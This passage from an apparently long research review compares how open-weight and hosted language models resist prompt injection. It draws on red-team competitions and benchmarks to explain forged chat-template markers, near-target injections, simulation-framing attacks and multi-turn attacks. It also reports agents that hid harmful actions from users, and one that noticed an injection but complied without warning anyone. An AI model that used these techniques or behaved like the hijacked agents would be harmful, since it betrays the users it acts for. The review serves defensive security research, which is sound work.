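| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Breaking up a marker also makes the input longer, but the researchers found that extra tokens alone barely weakened the attack. On three of the four models, most of the attack's power came from a setting that the person running the server controls. The researchers attribute this to chat training, in which a special token appears only where a new message really begins, so the model learns to treat what follows as a message. Qwen3-8B is the exception, and seems to recognise the forged message from its text.

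An option in Hugging Face's software breaks up the markers, but only those that the model's configuration file declares as special. Zhan and colleagues examined 67 different configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models, and found that 33 did not declare the markers around tool calls and tool results. Attacks built only from these undeclared markers still succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often than attacks using the same text in ordinary tokens.

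Fixing the setting is worthwhile but doesn't stop a determined attacker. In a search of more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers for each model, the best spelling came within 2 to 12 points of the original attack. On three models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar internal representation.

### Imitated markers on hosted models

Hosted APIs accept only text, and the provider decides how to turn it into tokens, so customers can't make this particular mistake. Imitated markers still work on hosted models, however. Edelman and colleagues placed fake user messages with imitation markers in tool results and compared them with the same requests from the real user. The two models below carried out a set of malicious tasks about as often in both cases. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the tasks when the request was fake and 28.6% when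 it was real. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 47.8% and 49.8%.

In a simpler set of harmless office tasks, the fake messages succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters, whereas some real tools filter their output. Even a local server that breaks up its markers properly is still unsafe, because it is roughly as vulnerable as these hosted models.

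Fisher's tests cover more models but are much less careful. He made a little over 5,000 attempts on 42 models, from 1.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, mostly trying to make the model repeat a meaningless test phrase. He ran only six trials per condition. Claude Opus 5 never obeyed a plain instruction in a tool result, but it obeyed twice when generic imitation markers surrounded the instruction and five times when the markers imitated Llama 3's. The rise from zero to two could easily be chance, but the rise from zero to five is hard to explain that way.

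He also found that models followed an injected instruction 88.5% of the time when they could also answer the user, and 34.4% of the time when they had to drop the user's question. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that injections are harder to resist when they leave most of the task intact. In a test where the model could issue refunds, 12 of 16 large models made at least one fraudulent payment, and 34 of the 144 attempts succeeded.

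Fisher reports correcting four scoring and design errors. One error was counting a model as compromised whenever the test phrase appeared, even if the model had quoted it while refusing. The phrase was also so artificial that some models seem to have detected that they were being tested. His exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the main pattern agrees with the results of Edelman and colleagues.

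### Small models

Home hardware limits the size of a local model. Fisher's graphics card could not run models with more than 14 billion parameters. He found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, failed 80 of 90 trials, while Gemma 3 4B failed none. Within Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, however, the failure rate fell from 94% for the smallest model to 34% for the largest. Fisher suspects that developers put more work into protecting their flagship models.

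More careful studies also find no steady trend with size. Nguyen and colleagues found that the larger model did better in the Llama and Gemma families, but Qwen2.5-32B (25.7%) did worse than Qwen2.5-14B (20.9%). In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B and 42.5% on Qwen-2.5-14B. They succeeded only 27.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as large as the smaller Qwen model and did the ordinary task about as well. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their competition that a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

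Small models can look safer than they are, because an agent that can't finish a task may also fail to carry out an attack. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks. A judge model counted 29.9% of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks on it as successful, but automatic checks for actual damage confirmed only 16.2%.

In *The security paradox of local LLMs*, Migdal (2025) argues instead that local models are easier to trick because they reason less well and have had less safety training. His employer, the software company Quesma, tested gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. One kind of prompt disguised a backdoor as a harmless hidden feature, and the model wrote the vulnerable code in 95 of 100 trials. Another distracted the model with a string of quick questions before asking for code that would download and run a stranger's program, and it worked 43.5% of the time.

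These rates are bad, but they come from one model, and Migdal gives no comparable figures for a hosted model. He made only "limited spot checks" of GPT-5, which appeared to resist the first attack but sometimes failed to resist the second. The prompts he prints are also ordinary coding requests, so they usefully test whether a model recognizes a dangerous request, but not whether it can distinguish the user's instructions from a third party's.

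### Quantisation

To fit a model into less memory, people often store its weights at lower precision, a process called quantisation. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of only sixteen values, and the copy is about a quarter of the original's size. The rounding slightly changes everything the model computes. This can matter when the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, because the first few words of a reply largely determine the rest.

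*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But in a different test, where the researcher supplied the first words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often at 4 bits (24.2%) than at full precision (18.0%). The third model showed no significant change, and another popular 4-bit format did not change the results for Llama or Qwen.

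*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports more harm from storing weights at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B complied with 54% of requests to deceive, up from 43%, and with 19% of unsafe requests, up from 15%. The second increase is only 13 answers out of 300 and could be chance. Storing the weights at 8 bits made little difference on either test. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to become far more compliant at 4 bits, but 42% of its answers were incoherent.

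Both studies measured refusal of harmful requests. An injected instruction can be harmless, so their results are weak evidence of how quantisation affects resistance to injection. Running the same injection test on the original model and on the exact copy to be used would give more direct evidence. This applies to hosted models too, because almost every language model with a large audience is quantised, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *the model you audit is not the model you ship*.

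### When the context fills up

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Software that makes room by deleting the oldest text would delete the system prompt first, unless it treats the prompt separately. An attacker could in principle exploit this by sending a very long document with an instruction near the end.

Well-built agents keep the system prompt in context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how an agent puts it at the start of every call to the model, however long the session has lasted. Codex's prompt for GPT-5 is several hundred lines long, and copying a prompt of that length into a local model with a small context window leaves less room for the work itself. Models also tend to reason less well as their input grows, so a rule may have less effect even when it is still in context.

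Rules that the user types during the conversation are more likely to be lost. When the context window fills up, most systems, including hosted ones, have a model summarise the conversation, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) is about the constraints that such summaries drop. An instruction such as "ask me before you send anything" could disappear. It is safer in the system prompt, and safer still as a confirmation step in the software. These studies concern ordinary constraints, so we can only guess how often a lost rule lets an injection through.

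### Switching off reasoning

Many recent open-weight models write out their reasoning before they act, and people who run them locally often turn this off to save time. Zhan and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable in one condition. When they broke up the forged markers, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time with reasoning on and 35.8% with it off, apparently because the model used its reasoning to infer from the text alone that a new message had begun. When they left the special tokens intact, turning reasoning off made the attack slightly more successful.

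A model can notice an attack and still comply with it. In Fisher's tests, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 identified the injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials, yet it complied 39 times and never warned the user. Fisher thinks it had guessed that the tester wanted it to comply. MiniMax M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials and complied in only five.

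## Red-team results for hosted and open-weight models

The best evidence that open-weight models resist injection less well than the leading hosted ones comes from Gray Swan, which has people attack both kinds of model under the same conditions. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 13 models did the same tasks with the same system prompts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the most resistant, and the open-weight models generally did much worse. But some hosted models did just as badly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant of the 13.

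### How the competition worked

The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made roughly 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email, online shopping or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8.

Each scenario started partway through a conversation, with the system prompt, the user's request and the agent's first tool calls already in place. One tool result, file or web page had a gap for the attacker's text. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker wins if the agent marks a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leaves it out of its summary. The designers kept the harmful actions close to the agent's real task, which makes them harder to recognise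 than a sudden request for passwords.

To succeed, an attack usually had to cause harm and stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model scored whether the agent's final reply revealed anything about the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge. In the rest, an attack failed if the agent took the harmful action but told the user about it.

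Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger who sends an email normally knows neither. Participants couldn't reply to the agent, but they could start again with new text as often as they liked. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant so that they wouldn't target a model because of its reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people.

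### Success rates in the competition

About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%. Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for the open-weight Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario that included them.

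Gemini did especially badly when it operated a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. It would have come last even without those scenarios, since 8.9% of attacks succeeded when it used ordinary tools. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time with ordinary tools, 3.1% with computer use and 2.5% with code. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may be more like the models' safety training data.

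Success rates varied more by model than by attack strategy. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with success rates ranging from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitates the model's own reasoning. That is less than a threefold difference, compared with a seventeenfold difference between the most and least resistant models. Most attempts combined several strategies, though, which blurs the differences between their success rates.

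The gap between models looks larger when an attack counts as successful only if the model also conceals the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% and hid it in about a quarter. Counting every harmful action would shrink the difference from seventeenfold to about eightfold. Disclosure afterwards helps only somewhat if an agent has already emailed a company's accounts to a stranger.

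For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so a resistant model only slows down an attacker who can keep trying. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, points out that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day. However, few of those documents will contain an attack as good as the ones in the competition.

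### Running the same attacks on every model

The success rates depend partly on how participants spent their time. Fifty people accounted for about 88% of the activity, and anyone who found a trick that worked on a model could reuse it in other scenarios. In a second test that avoids this problem, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these on all 13 models, as well as on Gemini 3 Pro and on Kimi K2 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. For models that can't read images, they left out the computer-use attacks and ran the other 2,449.

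| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | open | 53% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. The rest of the Claude family also resisted the attacks well, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. The open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were generally more vulnerable.

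The set contains more attacks from the models that broke most often, and each model faced its own attacks again. Qwen3 VL contributed 276 and Opus 4.5 only 44, but this explains very little of the gap. Even if all 276 of Qwen's attacks had worked on it again, about 48% of the attacks from other models would still have worked on it. At least half of the attacks from Opus worked on it again, so at most about 1.7% of the attacks from other models worked on it.

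### Attacks move down more easily than up

Attacks that work on a resistant model usually work on weaker ones too, but the reverse is rarely true. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Those that worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models.

Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. These rates are high given that successful attacks often fail when repeated on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks worked at least half the time, so an attack that had beaten Opus was about as likely to work on a different model as many successful attacks were to work again on their original target.

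Most of this follows if attacks differ in strength, models differ in resistance, and an attack works when it is stronger than the model's resistance. An attack that succeeds against the most resistant model will then succeed against the others, while most of the attacks that succeed against a weak model will be weak. Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be true, but the lopsided pattern would appear even if it were not.

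In one family of 63 nearly identical attacks, the injected text presents the situation as a simulation with its own controls. With small changes, the attack worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that many models share. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, according to Zou (2025), *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

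An attack refined on a strong hosted model will quite likely work on Qwen or Kimi as well, so people who run an open-weight model can't rely on attackers not knowing which one they use. Transferring attacks in the other direction is much harder. An attacker can practise unobserved on a downloaded copy of Qwen, but on this evidence that would produce almost nothing that works on Opus.

### Capability and special training

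More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of r = −0.31. Capability therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rate between models (r² ≈ 0.10). The best open-weight models tend to be somewhat less capable than the best hosted ones, but the weak correlation suggests that this alone doesn't explain the gap in resistance between them.

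Even that link could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.3, so if capability and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about 30% of the time. With only 13 models, r would have to be stronger than about −0.55 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 also don't fit a simple link, since both scored around 85% on the science questions but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini.

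Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones tended to be more resistant, as with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A developer's models probably share much of their training, so Dziemian and colleagues think training matters more than capability.

Meta-SecAlign, the specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, was also in the competition. The set of 2,679 attacks includes 217 that succeeded against it. The set was limited to nine per scenario for each model, so participants must have broken Meta-SecAlign in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that don't involve a graphical interface. The set includes 211 attacks against Kimi K2, so the training did not clearly make Meta-SecAlign more resistant than another open-weight model. Meta advised Gray Swan on hosting Meta-SecAlign, so a badly configured template is unlikely to explain the result.

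The competition did not include the original Llama 3.3 70B, so the results don't show how much the training helped. The trained model's poor result fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they let attackers adapt to this defence. The newer methods, SecPO and SecOPD, came out after the competition.

### Why system prompts can't explain this gap

In each scenario of the test with the 2,679 attacks, every model had the same system prompt (s), user request (r) and injected text (u′), so only the model (f) changed. Claude resisted about 97% of the attacks, while Qwen resisted fewer than half. The weakness of local models is often attributed to hosted models having better system prompts, but that can't explain the difference in this test.

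The providers' filters shouldn't explain it either, because Gray Swan asked providers to turn off any filters they normally run on their APIs. Home hardware is also an unlikely cause, because participants attacked all the models through the same website, and Gray Swan accessed at least one of them, SecAlign, through an API.

However, f includes the software that turns a conversation into tokens. Zhan and colleagues showed that some open-weight models are much easier to hijack when the server doesn't break up forged markers. Dziemian and colleagues found that imitation markers were especially effective against Claude and GPT, while open-weight models were more vulnerable to other strategies. This suggests that marker handling isn't the main reason for the gap, but the evidence is indirect because they did not check how each server handled markers.

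A provider could also place hidden instructions ahead of the customer's system prompt. A few lines about injection would be easy to add and hard for Gray Swan to notice. They probably would not have stopped many of these attacks, judging by tests of defensive prompts against adaptive attackers.

Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fair, but that prompt may not be the best one for each model. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same rules suit some models better than others, so someone who tunes the prompt to a particular open-weight model might get better resistance than Gray Swan measured. Running a local agent with no rules combines a weak prompt with a model that may already be less resistant.

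### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks in its competitions. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. The ASR at 15 was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

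At that point, the clearest gap was between Anthropic's models and nearly all others. Hosted models did not always rank near the top. Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's card was 27.0%, which is within the range of 24% to 53%.

Gray Swan now publishes results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant to indirect injection, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, had a 64.7% chance of failing, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher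 Scores*.

The formula for ASR at k can convert these figures into rough success rates for a single attack. Kimi's 64.7% corresponds to about one success in 15 tries, Nemotron's 94.3% to about one in six, and Argon's 2.3% to about one in 650. The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios. These rates apply to well-made attacks, so a crude injection in a random email should succeed less often.

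News reports singled out the best and worst models, which differ more than a typical hosted model and a typical open-weight one do. But iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, explained the tracker's purpose by saying that anyone who plans to host an open-weight model would want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in by default.

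A developer's position can change quickly, as Google's did. In the competition results that Dziemian and colleagues published in March, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of any model. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the same attacks much better when they tested it, and by December two Gemini 4 models led the tracker. Google hosted all of these models, so hosting can't explain the change. Better training probably explains much of it, though Google may also have added safeguards to its API.

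### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, a government evaluation by CAISI found a gap similar to the one in Gray Swan's 2026 results. It compared DeepSeek's open-weight models with leading American ones, giving agents ordinary tasks in simulated environments and putting malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. CAISI later said in a summary that the DeepSeek models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away users' login details.

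The figure of 12 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often either group failed. Rates of 1% and 12% would produce it, as would 8% and 96%, but a business might accept the first risk and not the second. The evaluation also covers only one open-weight developer, DeepSeek. It is good evidence that DeepSeek was well behind the American leaders in 2025, but weaker evidence about Kimi, Qwen or the models DeepSeek has released since. The competition supports the evaluation to some extent, since DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario it took part in.

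### Safeguards on the API

Gray Swan's later results separate the model from its safeguards less cleanly than the competition did. In the September benchmark, the Claude models ran without Anthropic's injection detector, but other companies' APIs may have included extra protection. Claude's lead over open-weight models therefore can't come from the detector, but Gemini's lead might come partly from similar protection.

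A rough calculation suggests that removing such a safeguard would not close the gap. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the detector stopped about 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. If Gemini 4 Argon had an equally effective safeguard during Gray Swan's test, its 2.3% would rise to about 15% without it. That result would no longer be outstanding, but it would still be far below Kimi's 64.7%.

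### Tailored attacks and shared data

Attacks work best on the models they were written for. Anthropic notes that models in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark than other models, and it now reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but a new model may still inherit weaknesses from a predecessor that people attacked.

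Gray Swan's partners may also have trained on the attacks it shares with them, though Dziemian explains that it holds others back to keep the benchmark useful. A model trained on the shared attacks will probably do better on the benchmark than on attacks from elsewhere. Such training still provides real protection, since criminals will use some of the same tricks, but it could exaggerate the partners' lead over developers who never received the data. It probably doesn't fully explain the rankings, since Gemini now leads the tracker and Dziemian and colleagues did not name Google as a partner in the first competition.

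The partners also have an interest in the results. Several sponsored or helped design the competition, including Anthropic, whose model won. Amazon and Meta did too, but their models, Nova 1 Premier and Meta-SecAlign, did poorly. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks and then came last in the tracker's injection test.

### Reasoning settings

Reasoning before acting can change a model's resistance to prompt injection, so Gray Swan turned it off for most models in the competition to make the comparison fair to models that can't reason. The exceptions were Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning seems to have helped Kimi, which failed on 30% of the 2,679 attacks with reasoning on and 35% with it off. So the settings probably favoured Kimi slightly over rivals such as Opus 4.5, and they aren't why Opus did so much better.

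Turning reasoning off doesn't always change the attack success rate in the same direction. In Anthropic's first coding test, without the detector, it raised the rate on Opus 5 from 2.68% to 3.61% but lowered it on Sonnet 5 from 0.3% to 0.15%. The setting is also easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had in fact used reasoning, because Anthropic's API had started turning it on by default. Differences as small as those in the coding test could change the order of two similar models, but they are tiny compared with the gap between Argon and Kimi.

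### Changing sets of attacks

The same model can get quite different results from the same company's tests. In Anthropic's July card, GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR at 15 was 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Sol's rate was 27.0% in the later run that OpenAI published. The change in the attacks may explain the increase, though Sol's settings or safeguards may also have changed.

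Results for Opus 4.5 vary even more from test to test. Attacks on it succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition and 2.5% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attack and 63% for a hundred. Opus did better than its rivals in all three tests, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

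The September benchmark did not test Qwen 3.8 on computer-use scenarios. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in those scenarios, with an ASR at 15 of 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. If Qwen 3.8 is also more vulnerable in them, leaving them out made its result look better than it should.

### Attackers who can follow up

Gray Swan's competition gave each injection one chance to work within a conversation. Results from Cisco suggest that the ranking could change if the attacker could reply to the model and build up to a request gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, attacked hosted models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success rates across the 15 models ranged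 from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for longer conversations.

In longer conversations, the failure rate rose from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro. Reasoning cut the success rate of long-conversation attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Cisco calls these attacks prompt injection, but the attacker was the person typing, and the categories include hate speech and specialised advice. Many of the attacks are closer to jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence of how a model treats a web page. Six months earlier, Cisco had tested eight open-weight models in the same two ways, and *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports vulnerabilities in all of them. The wide range of results among hosted models is another reason not to treat them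 as a single group. If an agent answers its own email, a stranger can read the reply and write back, so a test that allows only one attempt may overstate how well the agent would resist attacks.

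## Tests in which the gap shrinks or reverses

Several research groups also compared hosted and open-weight models in 2026, and their results are much less lopsided than Gray Swan's. In some tests the two kinds of model did about equally well, and in others an open-weight model beat a well-known hosted one.

### Wrong answers that look right

Gong and colleagues built the NTBench benchmark around near-target attacks, their term for injections whose intended output is close to the right answer. One example is the injection that moved the workshop from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. Another is an instruction to include the organiser's phone number in an accurate announcement, although the user wanted private contact details left out. A model that has learned to reject only instructions that abandon the task may follow either one.

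To produce such attacks in bulk, the researchers took a correct answer to each task and had a language model propose altered versions, each with one error or harmful change and a plain instruction asking for that change. They then removed altered answers that were still acceptable. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50 and the injected instruction asks for 51, whereas one of AgentDojo's standard attacks on the same task tells the agent to change the user's password.

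Each model faced the same three attacks per task, and none were tailored to a particular model. An attack counted only if the model hadn't made the same mistake without the injection. The table gives the ASR at 3, and the near-target columns cover attacks that instruct the model to make an error.

| Model | Weights | AgentDojo, standard | AgentDojo, near-target | Language tasks, standard | Language tasks, near-target |
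|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | 1.5% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1.5% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | open | 1.6% | 21.5% | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 4.4% | 27.6% | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 5.9% | 32.2% | 15.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 2.3% | 32.4% | 0.4% | 33.0% |

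On AgentDojo's standard attacks, every model does so well that their scores barely differ, and Kimi K3 ties with Opus 5. Near-target attacks separate the models, but not by whether they are hosted or open-weight. Opus 5 and Gemini resist these attacks best. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeed against Sol as often as against DeepSeek and about twice as often as against Kimi. In a set of code-completion tasks, the attack success rate against Sol rose from zero to 56.6%.

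Meta-SecAlign's rise from 3.2% to 36.7% on language tasks probably has to do with its training injections, which, like the question about dinosaurs, were unrelated to the task. The model may have learned mainly to ignore off-topic instructions.

In the AgentDojo tests, a near-target attack usually counted as successful if the agent called the right tool with the wrong details, whereas a standard attack had to change the simulated environment. This difference could make near-target attacks look more effective than they are. On the language tasks, however, a judge model scored both kinds of attack, and for most models the increases were at least as large as in the AgentDojo tests.

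Sol also ran with reasoning turned off, while Kimi, GLM, Gemini and Opus ran with a little reasoning. Gong and colleagues accessed GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi through their developers' APIs, so the results compare models rather than hosted and local set-ups.

Many near-target errors are also less serious than a stolen inbox. AgentDojo attacks designed to cause harm, rather than just a wrong result, succeeded 5.7% of the time against Sol, 8.3% against both Kimi and DeepSeek, and 12.8% against GLM. But on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, attacks succeeded more often against Sol (14.7%) than against Kimi (11.8%) or DeepSeek (10.4%).

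*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with different attacks. Some of its injections redirect an action that the user's task already requires, such as requesting $300 from a friend for dinner instead of $31. Others add a new action, such as sending someone the user's password. On a DeepSeek agent, redirecting an action succeeded more often than adding one.

### Two tests on OpenClaw

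*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The 169 attacks arrived through group chats, emails, local files, code repositories and a public web page. The attacker's aims included forwarding the user's mail, turning off the firewall and transferring money.

The last column of the table leaves out the 15 group-chat attacks, which succeeded against every model. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw gives everyone in a group the user label, so these results reflect the software more than the models.

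| Model | Weights | All 169 attacks | Without group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | open | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 29.6% | 22.7% |

Kimi clearly resisted attacks better than two of the three hosted models, Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5 also did better than those two when only email attacks are counted. Email attacks succeeded 6% of the time against each open-weight model, compared with 12% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6 still did best, with only three of the 154 remaining attacks succeeding against it.

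Most of the cases come from the same ten attack templates, and the researchers report neither repeated runs nor margins of error. GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini are too close to rank. Kimi's lead over them is probably real, since 13 attacks outside group chat succeeded against it, compared with more than 30 against each of the others. Different templates could still change that lead.

Attacks succeeded much more often in a second OpenClaw test, *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It used 120 cases set in ordinary jobs, such as software engineering and finance. The agent worked through a 64-turn conversation and met the attack after about 45 turns, in an email from a trusted sender, a web page or a skill file (instructions for doing a particular job). Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against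 DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1.

Both open-weight models therefore did better than GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, although it had been the least resistant model in Gray Swan's competition. Sonnet 4.6 did best on the most damaging actions, never forwarding login details or destroying data, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

Email attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded 6% of the time in one OpenClaw test and 60% in the other. Both tests used the same model and agent software, apart from any change of version, but the emails differed. Wei and colleagues refined theirs until they read like a natural part of the user's work, and sent them to an agent that had already been doing that work for some time. Many of Zhao and colleagues' emails used more recognisable tricks, such as a false record of approvals.

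### Small open-weight models

Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on INFUSE, the benchmark they also used for their results on defensive prompts. It has 40 tasks in which an agent uses a command line, and 56 attacks hidden in places such as files and program output. They ran the seven open-weight models on their own server with vLLM, so this test is the closest of these to real self-hosting.

With no defences, attacks succeeded on average 20.2% of the time against the open-weight models and 19.2% against the hosted ones. They succeeded far less often against Qwen3-4B (10.4%) than against GPT-5 (26.3%) or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (41.9%). GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

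Nguyen and colleagues warn that the lowest rate in the test, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is not evidence of resistance, because a cost limit cut the model's runs short. An agent that stops early may never read the injected text, or may read it but stop before following it. Without Sonnet, the hosted average is 20.7%, slightly higher than the open-weight average.

Weak models may have benefited in a similar way. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be hijacked more often (r ≈ 0.50), but the number of steps is probably not the cause. Although a longer run could give an agent more chances to follow an attacker, a given model's longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack than its shorter ones. The number of steps may just be correlated with other differences between models.

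None of the seven open-weight models has more than 32 billion parameters, and none is recent. The hosted group also includes old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. INFUSE is good evidence that a small model on a private server isn't always easier to hijack than a hosted one, but it can't show how today's large open-weight models compare with today's best hosted ones.

### When the attacker can revise

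NTBench, LivePI, ClawSafety and INFUSE each used the same attacks on every model. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when software revises each attack based on the agent's response. They tested four open-weight models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places injections in tool results.

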